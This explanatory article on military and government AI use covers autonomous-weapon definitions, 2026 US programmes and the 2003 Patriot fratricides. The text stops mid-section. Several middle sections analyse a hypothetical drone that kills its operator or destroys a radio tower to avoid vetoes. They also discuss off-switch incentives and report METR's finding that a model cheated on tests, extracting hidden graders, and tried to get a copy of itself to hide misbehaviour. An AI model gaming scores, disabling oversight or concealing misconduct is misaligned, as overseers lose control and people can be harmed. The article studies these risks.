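# Military and government use of advanced AI: goal-directed systems in combat and what governments keep from the public

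## What military AI is and how widely it is used

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military jobs that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in drone footage, forecasting which spare parts will run short, drafting a plan or steering a drone into a target. Some weapons that pick their own targets are far older than modern AI, while large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, reached most of the American military workforce only in 2026. One dispute about military AI is whether the people responsible for a machine that pursues an objective in combat can predict what it will do and stop it. Another is about secrecy, since governments withhold much of what they do with this software and outsiders have to piece it together from official statements, leaks and wreckage.

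### Narrow, general and goal-directed systems

Narrow AI is AI that developers build and train for one kind of task. Some weapon parts take two to five years to arrive, so the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs much of the US military's supply chain, wants software that predicts shortages early, according to one of its officials in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. Such software only produces a forecast, and a person decides whether to place an order.

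A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can handle many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. The Pentagon offers several such models on an internal website, GenAI.mil. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, one model, the military version of ChatGPT, supports unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

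Goal-directed systems choose their actions by how well they serve an objective. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are an example. Outlook India reports that, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry in June 2026, an operator selects an incoming Shahed, a type of long-range attack drone, and orders the interceptor to engage, and the interceptor can then carry out much of the chase by itself. To do that, it has to keep choosing whichever manoeuvre brings it closer to a moving target.

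An AI agent is a general-purpose model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on the results. A Pentagon team built one alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The team's leader says in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that the agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

Generality and goal-directedness are separate properties, though people often conflate them in public debate. An interceptor is narrow but strongly goal-directed, because it pursues only one class of object. A chatbot that summarises a regulation is general, but it pursues very little beyond the next answer. With tools and a long assignment, the same chatbot becomes an agent, which is both general and goal-directed. A system that does only one thing may therefore still do it in a way its designers didn't intend,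 and a very capable model may do nothing until someone types a question.

### The steps of an attack

The "kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result. Versions differ in detail, but five steps cover the essentials. Software can advise or replace a person at any step.

| Step | Software advises a person | Software takes the person's place |
|---|---|---|
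| Find | Flags movement in drone video for an analyst | A sensor picks up heat, sound or a radar echo and starts the sequence |
| Identify | Proposes a label, such as "air-defence radar" | Matches the object to a stored target profile and accepts the match |
| Decide | Ranks targets and suggests a weapon | Attacks whatever fits the profile |
| Strike | Helps an operator hold the aim | Steers the munition to impact, with or without a radio link |
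| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Judges the target destroyed, or attacks again |

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. It can handle nearly every step of the targeting sequence without firing a weapon itself.

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the term to weapons that, after a person activates them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Sensors measure features such as heat, shape, speed or weight, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a general profile. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. An autonomous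 weapon does not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated examples.

The Pentagon's definition is similar to the ICRC's. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator (DefenseScoop, 2023), and it expressly includes weapons that operators can override. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the 2012 definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The ICRC's categories do too. Under either definition, the Ukrainian interceptor, as the ministry describes it, falls outside the category because a person has already chosen the Shahed it chases.

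The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest, while the Pentagon regulates its own weapons by internal directive. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treated the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in policy. That September, according to Outlook India, states meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements of a definition but remained divided over binding rules.

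Military writers sort the degrees of human control by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of the attack:

- With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each attack.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person can stop it. A ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to cancel, works this way.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon completes the attack with nobody supervising.

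These are rough labels with no agreed legal force. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often speak as if it did. Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more cautiously than the definitions allow. The ICRC finds that operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time, and that armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. It also sees these limits loosening.

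A person can be "in the loop" without checking a machine's output carefully. An officer who spends an hour reviewing a recommended target and one who approves it in seconds are both in the loop. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. How much protection human review provides depends on whether the reviewer has time, independent information and the freedom to refuse.

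### The spread of military AI by the end of 2026

No government has published more about its military AI ambitions than the United States. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo on 9 January. It sets up seven lead projects, including Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Others cover simulation, office work, and turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours. The public list is deliberately incomplete, since the memo also refers to further initiatives in classified annexes.

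The memo stresses speed throughout. New commercial models must reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not written into law. The memo says openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its makers and users want. The memo offers no analysis to support this ranking of the risks.

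GenAI.mil is the most visible result. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the number of AI users at 80,000 in December and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune (2026) gave 1.7 million on 1 September, out of a workforce of about 3 million. A little more than three weeks later, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly figure is higher than the previous all-time total, but Fortune's number may have been out of date, since the department's AI chief had already given 1.7 million around the end of June, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. The arrival of ChatGPT may also have drawn people in, and the counts could also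 measure different things. All of them come from the Pentagon, and they don't show how much work the models do or how well they do it. Edwards also reports more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform.

Drones and robots are a separate effort with far more funding. The fiscal year 2027 budget request proposes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys such systems, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog. All drone and counter-drone items in the request together total nearly $74 billion. Congress decides how much of the request to grant.

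On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the method, "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers, engineers and companies develop systems together in short cycles, then test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. A day later the Army issued guidance that, according to a National Law Review summary, creates an Army command for autonomous systems and calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028.

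The joint command itself does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability. Accounts of the law differ. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute, while the National Law Review holds that the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress, although the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate must confirm the commander in either case. (US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is setting up an autonomous warfare command of its own, as Joint Base San Antonio reports. It is a regional body and easy to confuse with the national one.)

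In American government documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" means the same software that was previously called "artificial intelligence", though technologists use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence in every area. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term in September, and that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November with its programmes unchanged.

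Less is publicly known about military AI outside the United States, and most of it comes from what governments choose to announce. Outlook India collects the main statements. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that humans must keep primacy in military AI and that weapons must stay under human control, and Beijing has supported UN negotiations on military AI. This stated policy gives little idea of what Chinese forces have fielded. Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones choose targets. The main evidence that one did comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and investigators who studied the wreckage of a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia.

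Ukraine is more forthcoming because it has an interest in showing partners what it can do. Besides the interceptors, it announced in October that it had developed tools with a NATO centre to predict drone attacks and help plan artillery fire. Israel acknowledges using data-processing tools that help intelligence analysts cross-reference information. Its military maintains that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

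### The military case for AI

Supporters' first argument for military AI is speed. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American headquarters still follow a staff model some 200 years old and are too slow to fight China. It says AI that combines intelligence and recommends actions can cut decision times from days to minutes. If an opponent acts within minutes, a headquarters that needs days will be planning for a situation that no longer exists. But faster decisions may leave people too little time to notice mistakes. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring humans to judge, in context, whether an attack is lawful, and not to delegate that judgement to a machine.

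The most concrete argument for autonomy in drones is jamming. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and often on satellite navigation, and both Russia and Ukraine work hard to disrupt them. Onboard cameras and recognition software let a drone continue when the link fails. This justifies autonomous flight more easily than autonomous choice of target, because an operator can select the target before the signal drops. The benefit is also not guaranteed. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says a Pentagon analysis found many systems in Replicator, an earlier American drone programme, vulnerable to this kind of jamming.

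Armed forces also use AI because they are short of people. The head of the unit that built both tools says the Fort Campbell agent saved 85 hours on one workflow and another agent cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Neither figure comes with an error rate. Still, the claim is modest and easy to believe, because armed forces produce a great deal of paperwork and language models are good at handling it.

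It is harder to establish that AI makes weapons more precise. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) quotes Michael as wanting AI in weapon systems so that troops can "be more precise, to be faster, to make better decisions", and he adds that they should be as lethal as possible. If software reduces the number of wrong targets, it saves civilians and friendly troops, which would be a strong moral argument for using it. But a precise strike does not help if the target was misidentified, and according to the Newsmax account, software in Replicator's field exercises frequently failed to identify targets at all. Those exercises took place in 2025 or earlier and the technology has advanced since, so they are more a reason not to take precision for granted than evidence that it cannot be achieved.

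Rivals' programmes influence Washington most. In the Department of War's June 2026 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth puts adversaries' combined output at millions of unmanned systems a year and complains that the United States has been slow to field its own in quantity. That total covers unmanned systems generally, so it is a poor guide to how much AI adversaries have. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by telling an audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He has a point, since restraint by one side does not bind the other, but planners in Beijing and Moscow can reason the same way about American spending. The ICRC's answer is a treaty that would bind all sides, agreed before current practice becomes hard to reverse.

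## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator, and the argument behind it

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from hitting targets. He was describing a thought experiment that had never been simulated, and he corrected himself the day after the story reached the news. The story's reasoning doesn't depend on the event having happened, and it is still the simplest way to explain why a system that pursues a goal could be dangerous in combat.

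### What Tucker Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a summit that the Royal Aeronautical Society held on 23 and 24 May. He had helped develop a safety system that takes over the controls of an F-16 to save the pilot, and pilots resisted it because it took over the controls. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's account by Robinson and Bridgewater, covers his talk in a few paragraphs, under a heading about whether Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, is already here.

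In Hamilton's telling, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. The operator sometimes refused permission for a site that the drone had correctly identified, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat". So it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for that, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

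The Society published the report on 26 May. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, few people noticed until 31 May, when social media accounts began posting screenshots, often without mentioning that the drone was simulated. News outlets followed a day later. Vice, like the Society, described the test as simulated. A Channel 4 fact-check quotes a Fox News headline in which the drone kills its operator "before being told it is bad".

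On 2 June the Society added a correction. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical from outside the military. He said "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible anyway. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, gave a slightly different explanation, that journalists had taken an anecdote out of context. That fits poorly with Robinson and Bridgewater's quotation of Hamilton saying "We were training it in simulation", and his own admission is the better explanation. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact says it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners have run, or find out who devised the thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now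 Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* points out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. These are fair reasons not to treat the Air Force's denial as conclusive. But the only source for the event has withdrawn it, so no evidence remains that it happened.

Specialists disagreed about how plausible the story was. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that it could not have happened as Hamilton described it. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, was also sceptical, but on narrower grounds. He said that systems that learn from a score often do surprising things, usually because they follow an instruction too literally or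 find a loophole in the score, and rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose the designers of a drone want it to destroy enemy air defences while staying under its operator's control. They train it by giving it 10 points for each missile site it destroys. This score is a misspecified objective, a stated goal or score that differs from what its designers want, because it doesn't account for whether the drone stays under control.

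Suppose the drone finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes three of them, perhaps because one is next to a school. At 10 points per site, the drone scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it ignores the vetoes. The score doesn't count harm to the school, so if the software picks whichever course earns the most points, the vetoes are simply a loss of 30. Avoiding them becomes an instrumental goal, which is something a system pursues only because it helps achieve its main objective. This can happen without anyone programming the drone to be hostile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" applies the same reasoning to staying switched on, since a machine that is off can't achieve its objective.

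The argument so far explains why the drone would disobey its operator, but not why it would attack them. If the drone can fire despite a "no", it gains nothing by killing the operator. If it needs a "yes" for every shot, killing the operator would prevent it from firing at all. The attack helps the drone only with a human "on the loop", where it can fire unless the operator says "no". In Hamilton's account the operator says both yes and no, so it's unclear which design he had in mind. The War Zone raised this difficulty, asking whether a drone that required human approval would have needed the ability to rewrite its own rules.

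The table is for the design in which the drone treats silence from the operator as permission. In the three columns where the drone cuts off the operator, it does so before receiving any decision.

| Scoring rule | Obeys vetoes | Kills operator | Destroys tower | Flies out of radio range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| As above, minus 100 for killing the operator | 70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
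| As above, minus another 100 for destroying the tower | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 points only per site the operator approved | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each penalty blocks one route and leaves the others as attractive as before, so the designers would have to think of every route in advance and get the size of each penalty right. If the operator vetoes three sites, a penalty of 20 for killing the operator is too small, because the drone still nets 80 by doing so and only 70 by obeying. A penalty of 50 is enough in that case, but if the operator vetoes six sites, the drone earns 40 by obeying and 50 by killing the operator.

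The rule in the last row works much better. A drone that earns points only for approved strikes needs a living operator and a working radio. But it also gains from each extra approval, no matter how it gets it. If the drone's software can influence what the operator sees, it can present a doubtful site as a certain one, turn three vetoes into three approvals and score 100 again. Rewarding the drone for obeying vetoes has a different flaw. At 10 points per veto obeyed, it could nominate ten barns that any reasonable operator would refuse and collect 100 points for not attacking them.

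### A system that is unsure what its operator wants

A different approach is to stop treating the score as definitive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's aim is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

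Suppose the drone estimates a 90% chance that striking a certain site is worth 10 to the operator, and a 10% chance that the strike is worth minus 50 because civilians are inside. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. Switching itself off has a value of 0. If the drone waits, and the operator knows whether civilians are inside, only the good strike goes ahead, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10, or 9. That is 5 more than striking at once. A veto gives the drone useful information about the target, so destroying the source of that information would be a mistake by the drone's own standard.

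Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Write U for the value of the action to the human, and suppose the human always decides correctly. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The advantage is the expected benefit from the cases where acting would be good or the expected harm from the cases where acting would be bad, whichever is smaller. In the example, these are 9 and 5. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both kinds of case.

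The operator's decision gives no new information to a drone that is certain every site is worth 10, so waiting for that decision has no advantage. If the drone expects the operator to veto 30% of strikes, waiting yields an average of 7 per site, compared with 10 for firing at once. The drone in Hamilton's story had the same incentive. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human never makes a mistake.

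Human error also weakens the result when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the operator makes the wrong call 40% of the time, whether the strike would be good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 3.4, while striking at once is worth 4, so the drone does better not to wait. The break-even error rate in this example is about 36%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less when more is at stake, and they also find that a robot should stop deferring to a person whose judgment is poor enough. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. An officer with a few seconds per target and no evidence except the drone's own video is a far better judge than a toddler, but may still fall well short of the ideal.

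*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of either. This fixes the mathematics but leaves a bigger engineering problem. The game assumes a machine whose aim is what the human wants, and an armed drone is not such a machine if its designers can measure its success only by counting destroyed sites. The robot must also treat the human's choice as a judgement. If it treats a shutdown as a random event, waiting for the human is never better than the best of its other options. A drone under electronic attack may have trouble telling a human decision from a random event.

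### Which machines the argument fits

For a drone to deliberately plan the attack in Hamilton's story, its control software would need to model the operator, or at least the radio link, as something that affects the score. The drone would also need a way to attack the operator, which in practice means a weapon it can point at its own side. Finally, it would have to plan ahead, because killing the operator earns no points in itself and helps the score only when the operator would next have issued a veto.

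A simple drone that recognises images meets none of these conditions. Its developers trained the software to label pictures, and it does not add up points after training. It has no model of an operator and does not compare possible futures. Such a drone can still kill the wrong people if it mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, but the cause is a recognition error, and giving the operator a better veto helps to prevent such deaths. The Ukrainian interceptor is much like this drone, because its operator's existence does not affect how close it gets to the Shahed.

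A drone trained by reinforcement learning is a harder case. It tries actions many times in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, so it could learn to attack the tower without deliberately planning to. If the drone hits the tower in one run out of thousands and finishes with 100 points, training makes that sequence more likely next time. But this requires a simulator that contains a tower the drone can destroy and that continues scoring afterwards. Developers who put only missile sites into their simulation would never see the behaviour, which supports Shanahan's scepticism.

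An AI agent built on a large language model meets the conditions more easily. Its training text includes material about radios and chains of command. It can plan ahead, and its tools may include the settings of the network that its supervisors use. Whether it would act against them depends on its permissions and on the behavior it learned in training. The arithmetic above is a weaker guide here, because a language model does not add up points as it runs. The arithmetic describes what training may have rewarded, and testing is the way to find out what the model does as a result.

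### Evidence that trained systems exploit their scores

Scharre's favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris, the game of stacking falling blocks. It played badly, but it learned to pause the game just before the last block fell, so that it never lost. He told the story second-hand and as an illustration, and it comes from a much earlier generation of software, but it still shows the mechanism clearly. The designers wanted the program to play well, but they scored it on not losing, which it could achieve by pausing the game indefinitely.

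A more recent case comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. In June it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

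The model cheated so often that the measurement broke down. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in the same basic test setup. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

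| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it also thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals, so the 270-hour figure looks like a product of the cheating. The spread matters more here than any single number, because an evaluator who missed the exploits would have credited the model with more than twenty times the horizon that the usual rule gives.

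This is good evidence that capable systems find ways to score well without doing what their designers want, and that in 2026 they do so in complicated tasks as well as in video games. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because GPT-5.6 Sol got around a test and harmed nobody, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's records come closer to Hamilton's scenario. The incidents it shared with METR include a model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions, which bears on whether agents will stay within the scope that people authorise. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation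 as formal oversight.

### What combat adds

In war, unlike in a coding test, an opponent is trying to make the software fail. Hamilton had called AI "very brittle", meaning easy to trick, in an interview the year before his talk. The opponent can build decoys, send false signals or jam radios, and any of these may put a drone in a situation that its training didn't cover. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology at the research institute RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt, reporters for the military news site The War Horse, that a system outside its training context "might do completely unintended things". He also expects surprises when several AI systems operate around one another.

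Jamming is a particular problem for the design in which the drone treats silence as permission. An enemy jammer has the same effect as the ruined tower in Hamilton's story. The operator's three vetoes never arrive, so the drone, working as designed, attacks all ten sites, including the one next to the school. Requiring a "yes" for each shot removes this danger, but it lets the enemy stop the drone from firing by jamming its link. Some forces are moving to drones that need no link at all, and an operator can't veto an attack by a drone that receives no signals. At the same London summit, Charlie Lynn, of the British defence ministry's counter-drone office, said that potential adversaries were turning from drones that transmit signals to ones that operate autonomously.

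Combat also leaves fewer chances to correct a mistake. The trainers in Hamilton's story changed the score after the operator died and could have changed it again after the tower fell, without any real casualties. METR could mark a cheating run as a failure. In a war, a commander may learn about a bad objective only from the casualties, possibly after installing the same software in thousands of drones. When a coding model exploits a loophole, the result is a worthless program. An armed drone that does the same could kill people, because its ordinary actions are lethal.

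### Do testing and limited authority remove the danger?

Defenders of the Pentagon's approach saw the story as support for its existing practices. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, said her first reaction was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". Shanahan said the review process in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would have caught any such problem. Michael Horowitz, who helped revise the directive, thought the episode should increase public confidence because it showed the department thinking through hazards before running a simulation.

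Another simple answer is to limit the drone's authority. The War Zone asked why the imaginary drone merely lost points for attacking its own side, when its designers could have blocked such attacks with geofencing, a software limit tied to location. They could also have fitted a separate kill switch, or a mechanism that shuts off only the weapons. These measures seem decisive against Hamilton's drone. If the weapon can fire only inside a marked box of enemy territory, and only after a "yes", it can't fire on an operator outside the box, whatever the score. A short list of permitted actions is also safer than a list of penalties, because the designers don't have to foresee every bad act.

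The reply is less convincing for AI agents. A drone's permissions can be narrow, but an agent is useful because it can write code, send messages and use other software. Each of those permissions allows a vast number of actions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to make intermediate submissions, and it used them to extract the hidden tests.

Boudreaux considers it very difficult to test these systems in all the environments that matter, some of which the enemy chooses. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. METR finds the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it and OpenAI reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since that model might have learned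 to avoid detection. Conventional testing before release can't determine whether a later model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour. METR says that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Commanders can also remove safeguards. Shanahan spoke in 2023, before the Pentagon set up its Barrier Removal Board. The board may be able to waive the review he relied on, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute. The War Zone expected armed forces to increasingly see an operator in the loop as a hindrance, because more autonomous drones can act before an enemy has time to decide. A commander who keeps losing drones to jamming has a practical reason to let them fire without waiting for approval, and a drone allowed to do that would again score more without its operator.

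## Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system made by Raytheon, used fixed rules to tell missiles from aircraft and had no score to maximise. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men on board.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the software labels the track by comparing its flight path and other features with stored criteria. One label is "anti-radiation missile", meaning a missile that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. A human must approve firing in semi-automatic mode (human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it (human "on the loop").

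John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks the logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistakes are much more likely.

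### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (22 March in British documents, which use Greenwich time). A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, attributes the misidentification to the system's stored criteria, which were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

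Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. A ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The battery queried the Tornado and got no answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had checked the encrypted version, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

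The battery also lacked the wider picture of the airspace, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as the self-defence rules allowed, and killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (both named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*). If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

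US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery, its rules or its training. The British explanation is more useful because transponders sometimes fail, and an air-defence system has to cope when they do.

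### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Meanwhile, commanders had ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

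On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened, which is one of two. In this account, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected the same "missile", and its crew thought their battery was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

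In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft.

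*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, partly reconciles the two. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". White's jet may therefore have led to a false track without the software mistaking the jet for a missile. If so, agreement between the two batteries was poor evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have misled both.

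The accounts still differ on who decided to fire. According to Central Command, people ordered the launch on bad information. Hawley writes that no human decided to fire, and that the standby order meant to restore human control failed because an officer misunderstood what "ready" would do. His account explains more, since Central Command's summary leaves out how operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. But it is one specialist's interpretation, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

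### Why a small error rate was enough

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With numbers that uneven, software that almost always labels aircraft correctly can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

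If the software mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it will raise 4.1 false alarms on average over 41,000 flights. If it also detects all nine real missiles, there will be 13.1 alarms in total. A crew that fires at every alarm would be shooting at a friendly aircraft 31% of the time, even though the software gets 99.99% of friendly flights right.

That calculation assumes each flight had only one chance to be mislabelled, but there were about 60 Patriot units, and many radars could see the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The table applies the same error rate to the number of flights and to two illustrative numbers of observations. It assumes one correct alarm for each of the nine real missiles.

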